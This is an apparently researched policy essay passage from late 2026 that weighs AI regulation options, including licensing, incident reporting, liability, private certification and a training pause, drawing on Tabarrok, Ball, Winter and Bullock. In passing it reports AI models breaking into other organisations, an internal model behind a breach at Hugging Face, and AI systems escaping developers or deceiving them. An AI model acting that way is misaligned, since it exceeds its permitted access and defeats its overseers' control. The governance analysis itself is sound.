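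These pauses were partial and mostly short, and they followed embarrassing publicity. On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted this delay and that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned with human intentions. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

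Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It's less substantial compared with the speed of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks of a year completely would still make about 77% more progress than it had in the previous year. (Anthropic would lose less than six weeks' progress, because it continued its smaller research projects.)

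Anthropic had just become a listed company, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is consistent with Tabarrok's claim that asset prices reward companies for looking ahead, but one day's trading in a newly listed share is very weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

It is hard to predict developers' behavior from their promises. In February, Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause, yet by the end of the year it had slowed down twice. The forecast that developers will race regardless of danger looks too pessimistic, but anyone who expects them to restrain themselves has to explain why models from all four companies had broken into other organisations before any of the companies announced a pause.

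Amodei doesn't think restraint by individual companies is enough. He called for a federal law with mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and power to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic would probably cope with the law Amodei proposed better than a smaller competitor would, so Yandle would look for a bootlegger, someone who profits from a rule that others support on moral grounds. But a company already bearing the cost of a delay would want its rivals to bear it too, even if its only motive were safety.

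### Scoring the sceptics' predictions

The predictions that follow from Tabarrok's essay have had more than two years to come true. The table gives a score for each one as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Governments won't regulate misalignment | Refuted |
| Armies will race to adopt AI whatever rules apply to private developers | Borne out, but hardly tested |
| The early rules will mainly protect organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions | Refuted for frontier safety laws, undecided for AI laws in general |
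| Permits for AI models will burden newcomers most | Undecided |
| Politicians will use warnings about catastrophe to support unrelated measures | Undecided |
| Others will later turn safety laws to different ends | Undecided for AI laws, borne out for one older law |

California's law covers loss of control and models that deceive their developers, and the European code treats loss of control as a risk that developers must address. Legislators have therefore understood misalignment well enough to put it in legal texts, contrary to the original prediction that governments would ignore the problem. A sceptic could fairly object that California requires a report on a loss of control only after somebody is hurt, which is barely regulation.

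The military prediction looks right. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from parts of its supply chain. But American developers faced so few civilian rules that we still don't know how strict ones would affect military adoption.

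Three advocacy groups drafted SB 53, and the law does nothing for copyright holders or drivers. Large developers gained the most from late changes, which spared them audits and higher fines. Olson's theory would predict this, since they had the most at stake, but they used their influence to weaken the rules rather than to shut out competitors. Looking only at frontier safety laws necessarily leaves out copyright laws, so a fair test would sort all 131 state AI laws passed in 2025 by who benefits from them.

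No American government has introduced permits for frontier models, so the prediction about newcomers hasn't been tested. The existing rules and bills mostly exempt small developers. Utah's bill, for example, reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. A law like the one Amodei wants would be a much better test, because it would let a regulator block a model.

Some politicians have attached other causes to safety bills. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing service, and Utah's bill required child-protection plans for chatbots. But public computing could help independent safety researchers, and Fiefia, who proposed the Utah bill, could have proposed protecting children even if nobody feared extinction. Nobody has shown that these measures passed, or would have passed, because of warnings about catastrophe.

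The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence for the last prediction. The Pentagon excluded the company under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which Congress passed after warnings that foreign governments might secretly use Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment for spying or sabotage. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon openly what it wouldn't allow. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one, though it accepted that the company's intentions may have been noble. The majority relied on a broad reading of "manipulate", which LawAI argues could cover almost any deliberate decision about a product's design. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, so the ruling may not stand.

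The government took more than seven years to use the law in this way. California's AI law has been in force for less than a year, and the only official proposal so far to expand it would require developers to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

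## Verdicts on particular AI rules under each baseline

An adviser choosing among AI rules now has to forecast, from a short record, what later officials will do with each one. The forecast depends heavily on the kind of rule. For example, lobbyists will put far more pressure on an office that can block a product than on one that only collects reports.

### Licensing

For a planner, the main reason to require approval in advance is that some harm can't be undone. Suppose a new system would bring benefits of 10 a month but has a 2% chance of doing damage of 5,000, for an expected damage of 100. If three months of testing would show whether the system is dangerous, the planner would require it, because the delay gives up benefits of 30 but avoids expected damage of 100. But if officials could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done only a tenth of the damage, the expected damage from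 releasing it first would be 10, and the planner would skip the tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for something close to licensing in an essay quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Independent evaluators would test the largest models for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

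Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central AI regulator could become a "legal chokepoint". AI threatens the incomes of people in education, health care, law, finance and the media, who belong to some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. Each group could press the same office to slow AI down or make it less useful. A profession might ask, for instance, that a licensed member review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball worries less about AI companies using the regulator to keep out competitors, because he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

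Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California's SB 1047 was pending, imagines how this might happen. An agency is charged with preventing catastrophes, but few dangerous models appear, and its staff want to prove their worth. Parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, which alarms the teachers' unions. Legislators ask the agency whether the models follow the state curriculum. The agency has no authority over that, but its budget is at risk, so it reviews the developer's safety paperwork again and finds the assurances inadequate. The legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

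The story is invented, and the AI companies in it hardly resist, though by Olson's reasoning they should be formidable opponents because they are few, rich and easy to organise. The unions also don't need an AI agency, since they can ask the legislature for restrictions directly. An agency makes things worse only if it gives in to them more easily than legislators would. That is plausible, because an official can tighten a safety standard without a public vote, and one refusal could keep a model out of every school, hospital and law firm at once.

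The verdict depends heavily on how good the tests are. If a test reliably picked out dangerous models, an official who wanted to fail a safe one to please a union would have to falsify the result. Without such a test, the official has to use judgment, which is easier to influence. In the example, tests that catch only half of dangerous systems still save 50 at a cost of 30. But if lobbying stretches the delay from three months to six, the cost rises to 60 and the office does more harm than good.

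A licence for release would also not cover internal models like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. To cover them, the government would have to license training or internal use, which would mean approving many more decisions.

The nearest real alternative requires outside scrutiny without giving anyone a veto. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A bad audit can embarrass a company but can't take its product off the market, so a union would gain little by influencing the auditors.

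Winter and Bullock also oppose early licensing. They argue that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They accept that strict rules may become necessary if serious dangers start to appear. Waiting until then is reasonable if the warning signs come before the worst harm. In the example, this means assuming that officials could withdraw the system in time.

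### Transparency and incident reporting

Rules that only require information are weak by an ideal planner's standard, because a report doesn't make anyone safer until someone acts on it. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, under which companies publish information, from reporting requirements, under which they send it to a government agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's claims, while confidential reports can include details that would help competitors or criminals if published. Winter and Bullock think the federal government should collect the confidential reports, since states generally lack the staff and security to handle them.

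Both kinds of rule place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. None of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea.

Publishing a company's safety argument could help even if no regulator acted on it, as Kokotajlo pointed out in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. If the whole argument was that the company had trained its system to behave well and seen no evidence of deception, the public would at least know that the company had no better argument.

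Reporting rules are both weak and hard to misuse because the office that receives the reports can't withhold anything a developer needs. Professions threatened by AI therefore have little reason to capture it. The main political risk is that the rules will leave out important events, as California's and Europe's definitions of an incident did.

The gain over inaction is also fairly small, because leading developers were already publishing safety policies before any law required it. The law mainly keeps them from stopping when publishing becomes inconvenient, and makes them disclose accidents they might prefer to hide. That still seems worth the few emails and documents the law requires.

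### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Many supporters of reporting rules want them partly as preparation for later rules. Regulators who have read incident reports for several years should write better safety standards, and legislators who have passed one AI law may find the next one easier to pass. But a weak law could also use up political will if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem and move on.

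A reporting law's effect on the chance of passing a stricter law could easily matter more than the reports themselves. Suppose the reporting law is worth 1 and a strict safety law would be worth 20. The reporting law's total value doubles to 2 if it raises the chance of the strict law by five percentage points, and falls to zero if it lowers that chance by the same amount.

For people who expect strict rules to do harm, these political effects count the opposite way. One reader replied to Hyperdimensional that California might need a minimal rule to fend off a much worse one, because politicians would write a new law in a panic if there were a scandal and no agency to deal with it. This reader would see it as an advantage if a weak rule used up the political will for a stricter one. So campaigners who hope a reporting law will lead to stricter rules can support it alongside campaigners who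 hope it won't.

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, who may be more willing to grant a large favour after granting a small one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed this research in 1983 and found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. Recent AI laws are better evidence, because legislatures differ from people answering a stranger's request.

These laws give some support to the idea that weak rules lead to stronger ones. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Illinois bill largely copies California's transparency law but adds the yearly audits that California had removed. The Illinois legislature passed it in May 2026, before the public knew about that summer's breaches, so the breaches can't explain the added audits. California also went further on 9 September, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Nine days later,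 he ordered officials to speed up the laws and consider stronger measures.

Growing public concern about AI could have produced both the weak laws and the stronger ones. But Illinois was able to copy the text of California's earlier law, which probably saved work and arguments.

A weak rule most clearly prevents a stronger one when it does so by law, as the FRONTIER Act would have done by barring states from going further. An adviser who supports reporting as a first step should therefore check for such a clause before worrying about legislators' enthusiasm. If there is none, the reporting rule is acceptable on the evidence so far.

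### Liability

Liability appeals to people who distrust agencies. If developers had to pay for all the damage their systems did, they would want to take every precaution worth its cost, and no official would need to know which precautions those were. Courts also deal with harm that has already happened, while legislators have to imagine it. The planner would worry mainly that developers can't always pay. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so if its system did $5 trillion of damage, it would bear no more than a tenth of that, even with perfect courts.

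Real courts are also an inefficient way to compensate victims. Ball reports that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines, which works without ordinary lawsuits, delivers about 85%. This inefficiency matters less for deterrence, because a developer who expects to pay $100 million has the same reason to be careful whether the victims receive $85 million or $50 million.

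Unpredictable judgments are a bigger problem for deterrence. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if the start-up was more to blame. A judge and jury with no expertise might then set the first real safety standards for AI, in whichever case came to court first.

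Ball also objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used its electricity. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the owner were liable for everything the drinkers did with their intelligence, no one would sell the water.

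But a power company can't tell a burglar's electricity from anyone else's, whereas an AI developer can sometimes see that a customer is planning a crime. Ball lists monitoring for illegal requests among the precautions for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so the comparison is a better argument for replacing liability with regulation than for having neither. Ball opposes having neither, because he thinks it unjust to leave all the work of dealing with AI-assisted crime to the police and the taxpayer.

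He doesn't object to liability when an AI system escapes from its developer and starts defrauding people. The breaches of 2026 were closer to this than to customer misuse. But it isn't certain how American courts would treat them, so liability may be weakest in the kind of case where its critics accept it.

An agency could instead require precautions before anyone is hurt, or a law could make developers buy insurance against damage they couldn't pay for. But in the 1980s, according to Ball, vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and even city governments struggled to afford or obtain insurance because insurers couldn't predict how courts would rule.

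The choice of baseline matters less for liability than for licensing. Under either baseline, liability is useful for ordinary harm and inadequate for a catastrophe. This verdict would change if courts refused to hold developers responsible for what their AI agents do, or if insurers were willing to cover losses much larger than developers could pay.

### Private certification

Ball proposes to replace the single regulator with several private ones. A government commission would license organisations with technical and legal expertise and enough independence from the industry. Each organisation would write its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit them every year. In return, a developer could no longer be sued by people injured by customers who misused its models. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit or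 gross negligence, and developers would remain liable for systems that escaped from their control.

Competition gives the certifiers a real advantage over a licensing office. It is supposed to keep them efficient, because a developer that found its certifier slow or needlessly expensive could switch to another, or leave the scheme and risk lawsuits. A teachers' union that captured one certifier would also gain little, because the certifier's clients could leave.

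Only the developers choose the certifier. They can leave one that is too strict, and the people at risk have no say even when the certifier is too lax. Public-choice scholars would expect certifiers to compete for developers by being lenient, just as they expect officials to please the groups that control their budgets.

Ball anticipates this race to the bottom. The commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all the certifier's clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for accepting careless ones.

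That reason may not be strong enough. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer 30 more than a lenient one, and losing the protection would cost it 200. The developer will choose the lenient certifier unless doing so raises its chance of losing the protection by more than 15 percentage points. If most leading developers used the same certifier, they would also lobby the commission not to punish it. Ball intends the commission to use this power only for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was merely lax might go unpunished until after a disaster.

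The scheme also depends on the courts that Ball criticises. A developer will pay for strict audits only if it fears lawsuits more than it dislikes the audits. If a legislature limited damages or courts usually sided with developers, few developers would join the scheme.

California has now tried a much weaker version in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law and its earlier versions, one of which would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, and then removed the presumption. In the final law, the fact that a developer has had an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

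The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. Before the final amendments, auditors were to check whether an AI system met the minimum safety requirements of state law. They will now check whether the company has the internal controls it needs to comply, which is easier to establish but reveals less about the system.

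From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to join a state register before carrying out such audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company.

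Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the companion law, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework". But the developer will still choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 forbids a designated auditor to accept a fee that depends on the result, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again. An auditor who charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years could lose $18 million in future income by writing a harsh report in the first year.

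Anthropic has suggested that government or a pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. A regulator could also assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose. Either change would make auditors more independent of the industry but end much of the competition that Ball values. The body that assigned the auditors would also become worth capturing.

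SB 813 is so weak that it is hard to misuse. Like a reporting rule, it may matter mainly as preparation for later rules. California's trade associations had opposed compulsory audits, arguing in part that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. By July 2026, at least four California bills had lost their audit requirements, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new laws will make that objection harder to repeat. OpenAI supported them, but the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed them because they create separate standards for one state.

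The law is worth trying, but legislators should be slower to offer the legal protection in the original proposal. They could first see whether auditors who report serious problems keep their clients. If these auditors do, competition is less dangerous than public-choice theory predicts, and the case for Ball's full scheme is much stronger.

### A pause or a slower pace

In the planner models, slower development can give safety research time to catch up and lets society learn more before it depends on a dangerous technology. But everyone also waits longer for the benefits, and some people die in the meantime. Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett tried to compare these benefits and harms of delay in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay.

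Barnett pointed out that about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If AI that went well would prevent those deaths, a one-year pause has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for someone who cares mostly about people alive today.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the pause would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. Write *m* for the yearly death rate and *p* for the risk of catastrophe without a pause, and assume that AI would end all other deaths if it went well. The pause improves people's chances if it cuts the risk by more than

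*m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)

This comes to 0.63 percentage points when *p* is 10% and 0.14 when *p* is 80%. If AI would never prevent more than a tenth of ordinary deaths, a year's delay would cause about a tenth as many deaths, and the threshold would be lower still.

An average also hides differences between people. For someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year, the pause would have to cut a 10% risk by 4.7 percentage points. Old and young people who agree about AI could therefore reasonably disagree about a pause, even if they ignore future generations.

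Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause and improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. He thought this improvement would justify the pause even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a ten-point improvement would remove nearly all of it. He found it plausible that the benefit of a pause could exceed the 0.7%, but doubted people's explanations of how a pause would make AI safer.

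They were mostly discussing a pause that works. Another commenter, Rudi C, thought politics favoured a selective pause, in which powerful organisations carried on while everyone else stopped. Kokotajlo replied that most campaigners wanted the pause to apply to the leading labs. Even so, legislators might still exempt military projects or companies with defence contracts.

Suppose a full pause would cut the risk by 5 points, while a selective one would raise it by 1 point by leaving the work to less careful developers. Either would delay the benefits by a year, a loss equivalent to 0.7 points of risk. Campaigning for a pause is then worthwhile if the chance of getting a full pause rather than a selective one is above 28%. If someone thinks a full pause would cut the risk by only 1 point, that chance has to be above 85%. So a person could be fairly sure that a full pause would save lives and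 still be right to oppose a campaign for one.

Kokotajlo didn't expect a pause to happen, because he thought the companies were too powerful. One alternative is to let the pace depend on safety. The law Amodei wants would do this by blocking unsafe models. It could avoid a year's delay when nothing is wrong, and could delay a model for more than a year when something is. But somebody has to decide which models are safe enough, so the proposal depends on good tests and independent officials, as licensing does. A pause with fixed dates needs less judgment, which makes exemptions easier to spot.

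### The verdicts side by side

The table gives a verdict on each kind of rule as of the end of 2026. The second column assumes the government carries out the rule as designed, and the third takes likely political results into account.

| Rule | If carried out as designed | As politics would probably make it | Main real alternative | Fact that could change the political verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
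| Licensing | Adopt where harm is irreversible and tests work | Not yet | Compulsory audits without a veto | Tests can reliably pick out dangerous models |
| Transparency and incident reporting | Adopt, but far from enough | Adopt | Voluntary disclosure | The law would block stronger rules |
| Liability | Adopt for harm that developers can pay for | Keep as a backstop | Safety rules set by an agency | Courts won't hold developers responsible for their agents |
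| Private certification | Adopt if certifiers are strict | Try it without legal protection for developers | Audits paid for from a common fund | Strict certifiers keep their clients |
| One-year pause | Adopt if it cuts risk by more than about 0.6 points | Oppose unless it would bind leading labs and armies | Limits that depend on safety | Governments can verify that all leading projects have stopped |

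The 0.6 figure applies to someone who cares only about people alive today and thinks the risk would be 10% without a pause. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

### Designing rules for bad politics

If the main objection to a rule is what politicians will do to it later, legislators can try to limit those later politicians, for example with a sunset clause, which repeals the rule after a few years unless the legislature renews it. That protects against an agency that outlives its purpose or keeps expanding its powers. But an industry can then end the rule by blocking renewal, which is usually easier than getting a law repealed, and developers may put off expensive precautions if they expect the rule to lapse. A sunset clause therefore suits licensing better than reporting, since an unnecessary reporting rule does little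 harm if it lasts too long.

Legislators can also give an agency a narrow mandate. Ball's commission could license and investigate certifiers but would have no general power to make rules. A regulator like this would find it harder to start inspecting the school curriculum, but also harder to respond to an unforeseen danger.

Winter and Bullock illustrate the problem with California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law. They admit that this gives up some democratic accountability.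 Hyperdimensional raises a concern about this kind of power, since an agency that could redefine its own scope could be pressed to expand it.

A third option is to regulate companies instead of models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and Ball notes that early thresholds based on a model's characteristics missed the first reasoning models, which did much of their learning after the main training run. A company-wide rule could cover all of a company's models, including internal ones, along with its security and research practices. It would have covered the internal model in the Hugging Face breach. But the rule might not cover a small company with a dangerous model. The regulator would also deal with the same few large companies year after year, which Ball acknowledges makes capture a serious concern.

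Winter and Bullock's plan is to build capacity first. Officials would collect reports, hire experts, learn to test models and prepare for emergencies. Legislators could also pass rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model acquiring a particular ability. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waited for unmistakable danger would probably start too late.

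Winter and Bullock think almost any amount of public money would be worth spending on this. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify a programme, even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. The argument is stronger for money than for political capital, which they also want governments to use, because time and votes used on one bill aren't available for another. It also assumes that a programme that doesn't help does no harm. Someone who expects a more capable agency to misuse its powers wouldn't accept that assumption.

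This strategy mainly gives up early protection. If the worst accident comes without warning, a government that was still preparing will have done little to prevent it. The strategy also faces the same political problems as the other proposals, because a legislature has to fund the preparation. Congress often gave bipartisan support to export controls on AI chips, but according to Ball, it underfunded the agency that enforces them, and the agency was still using outdated computer systems.
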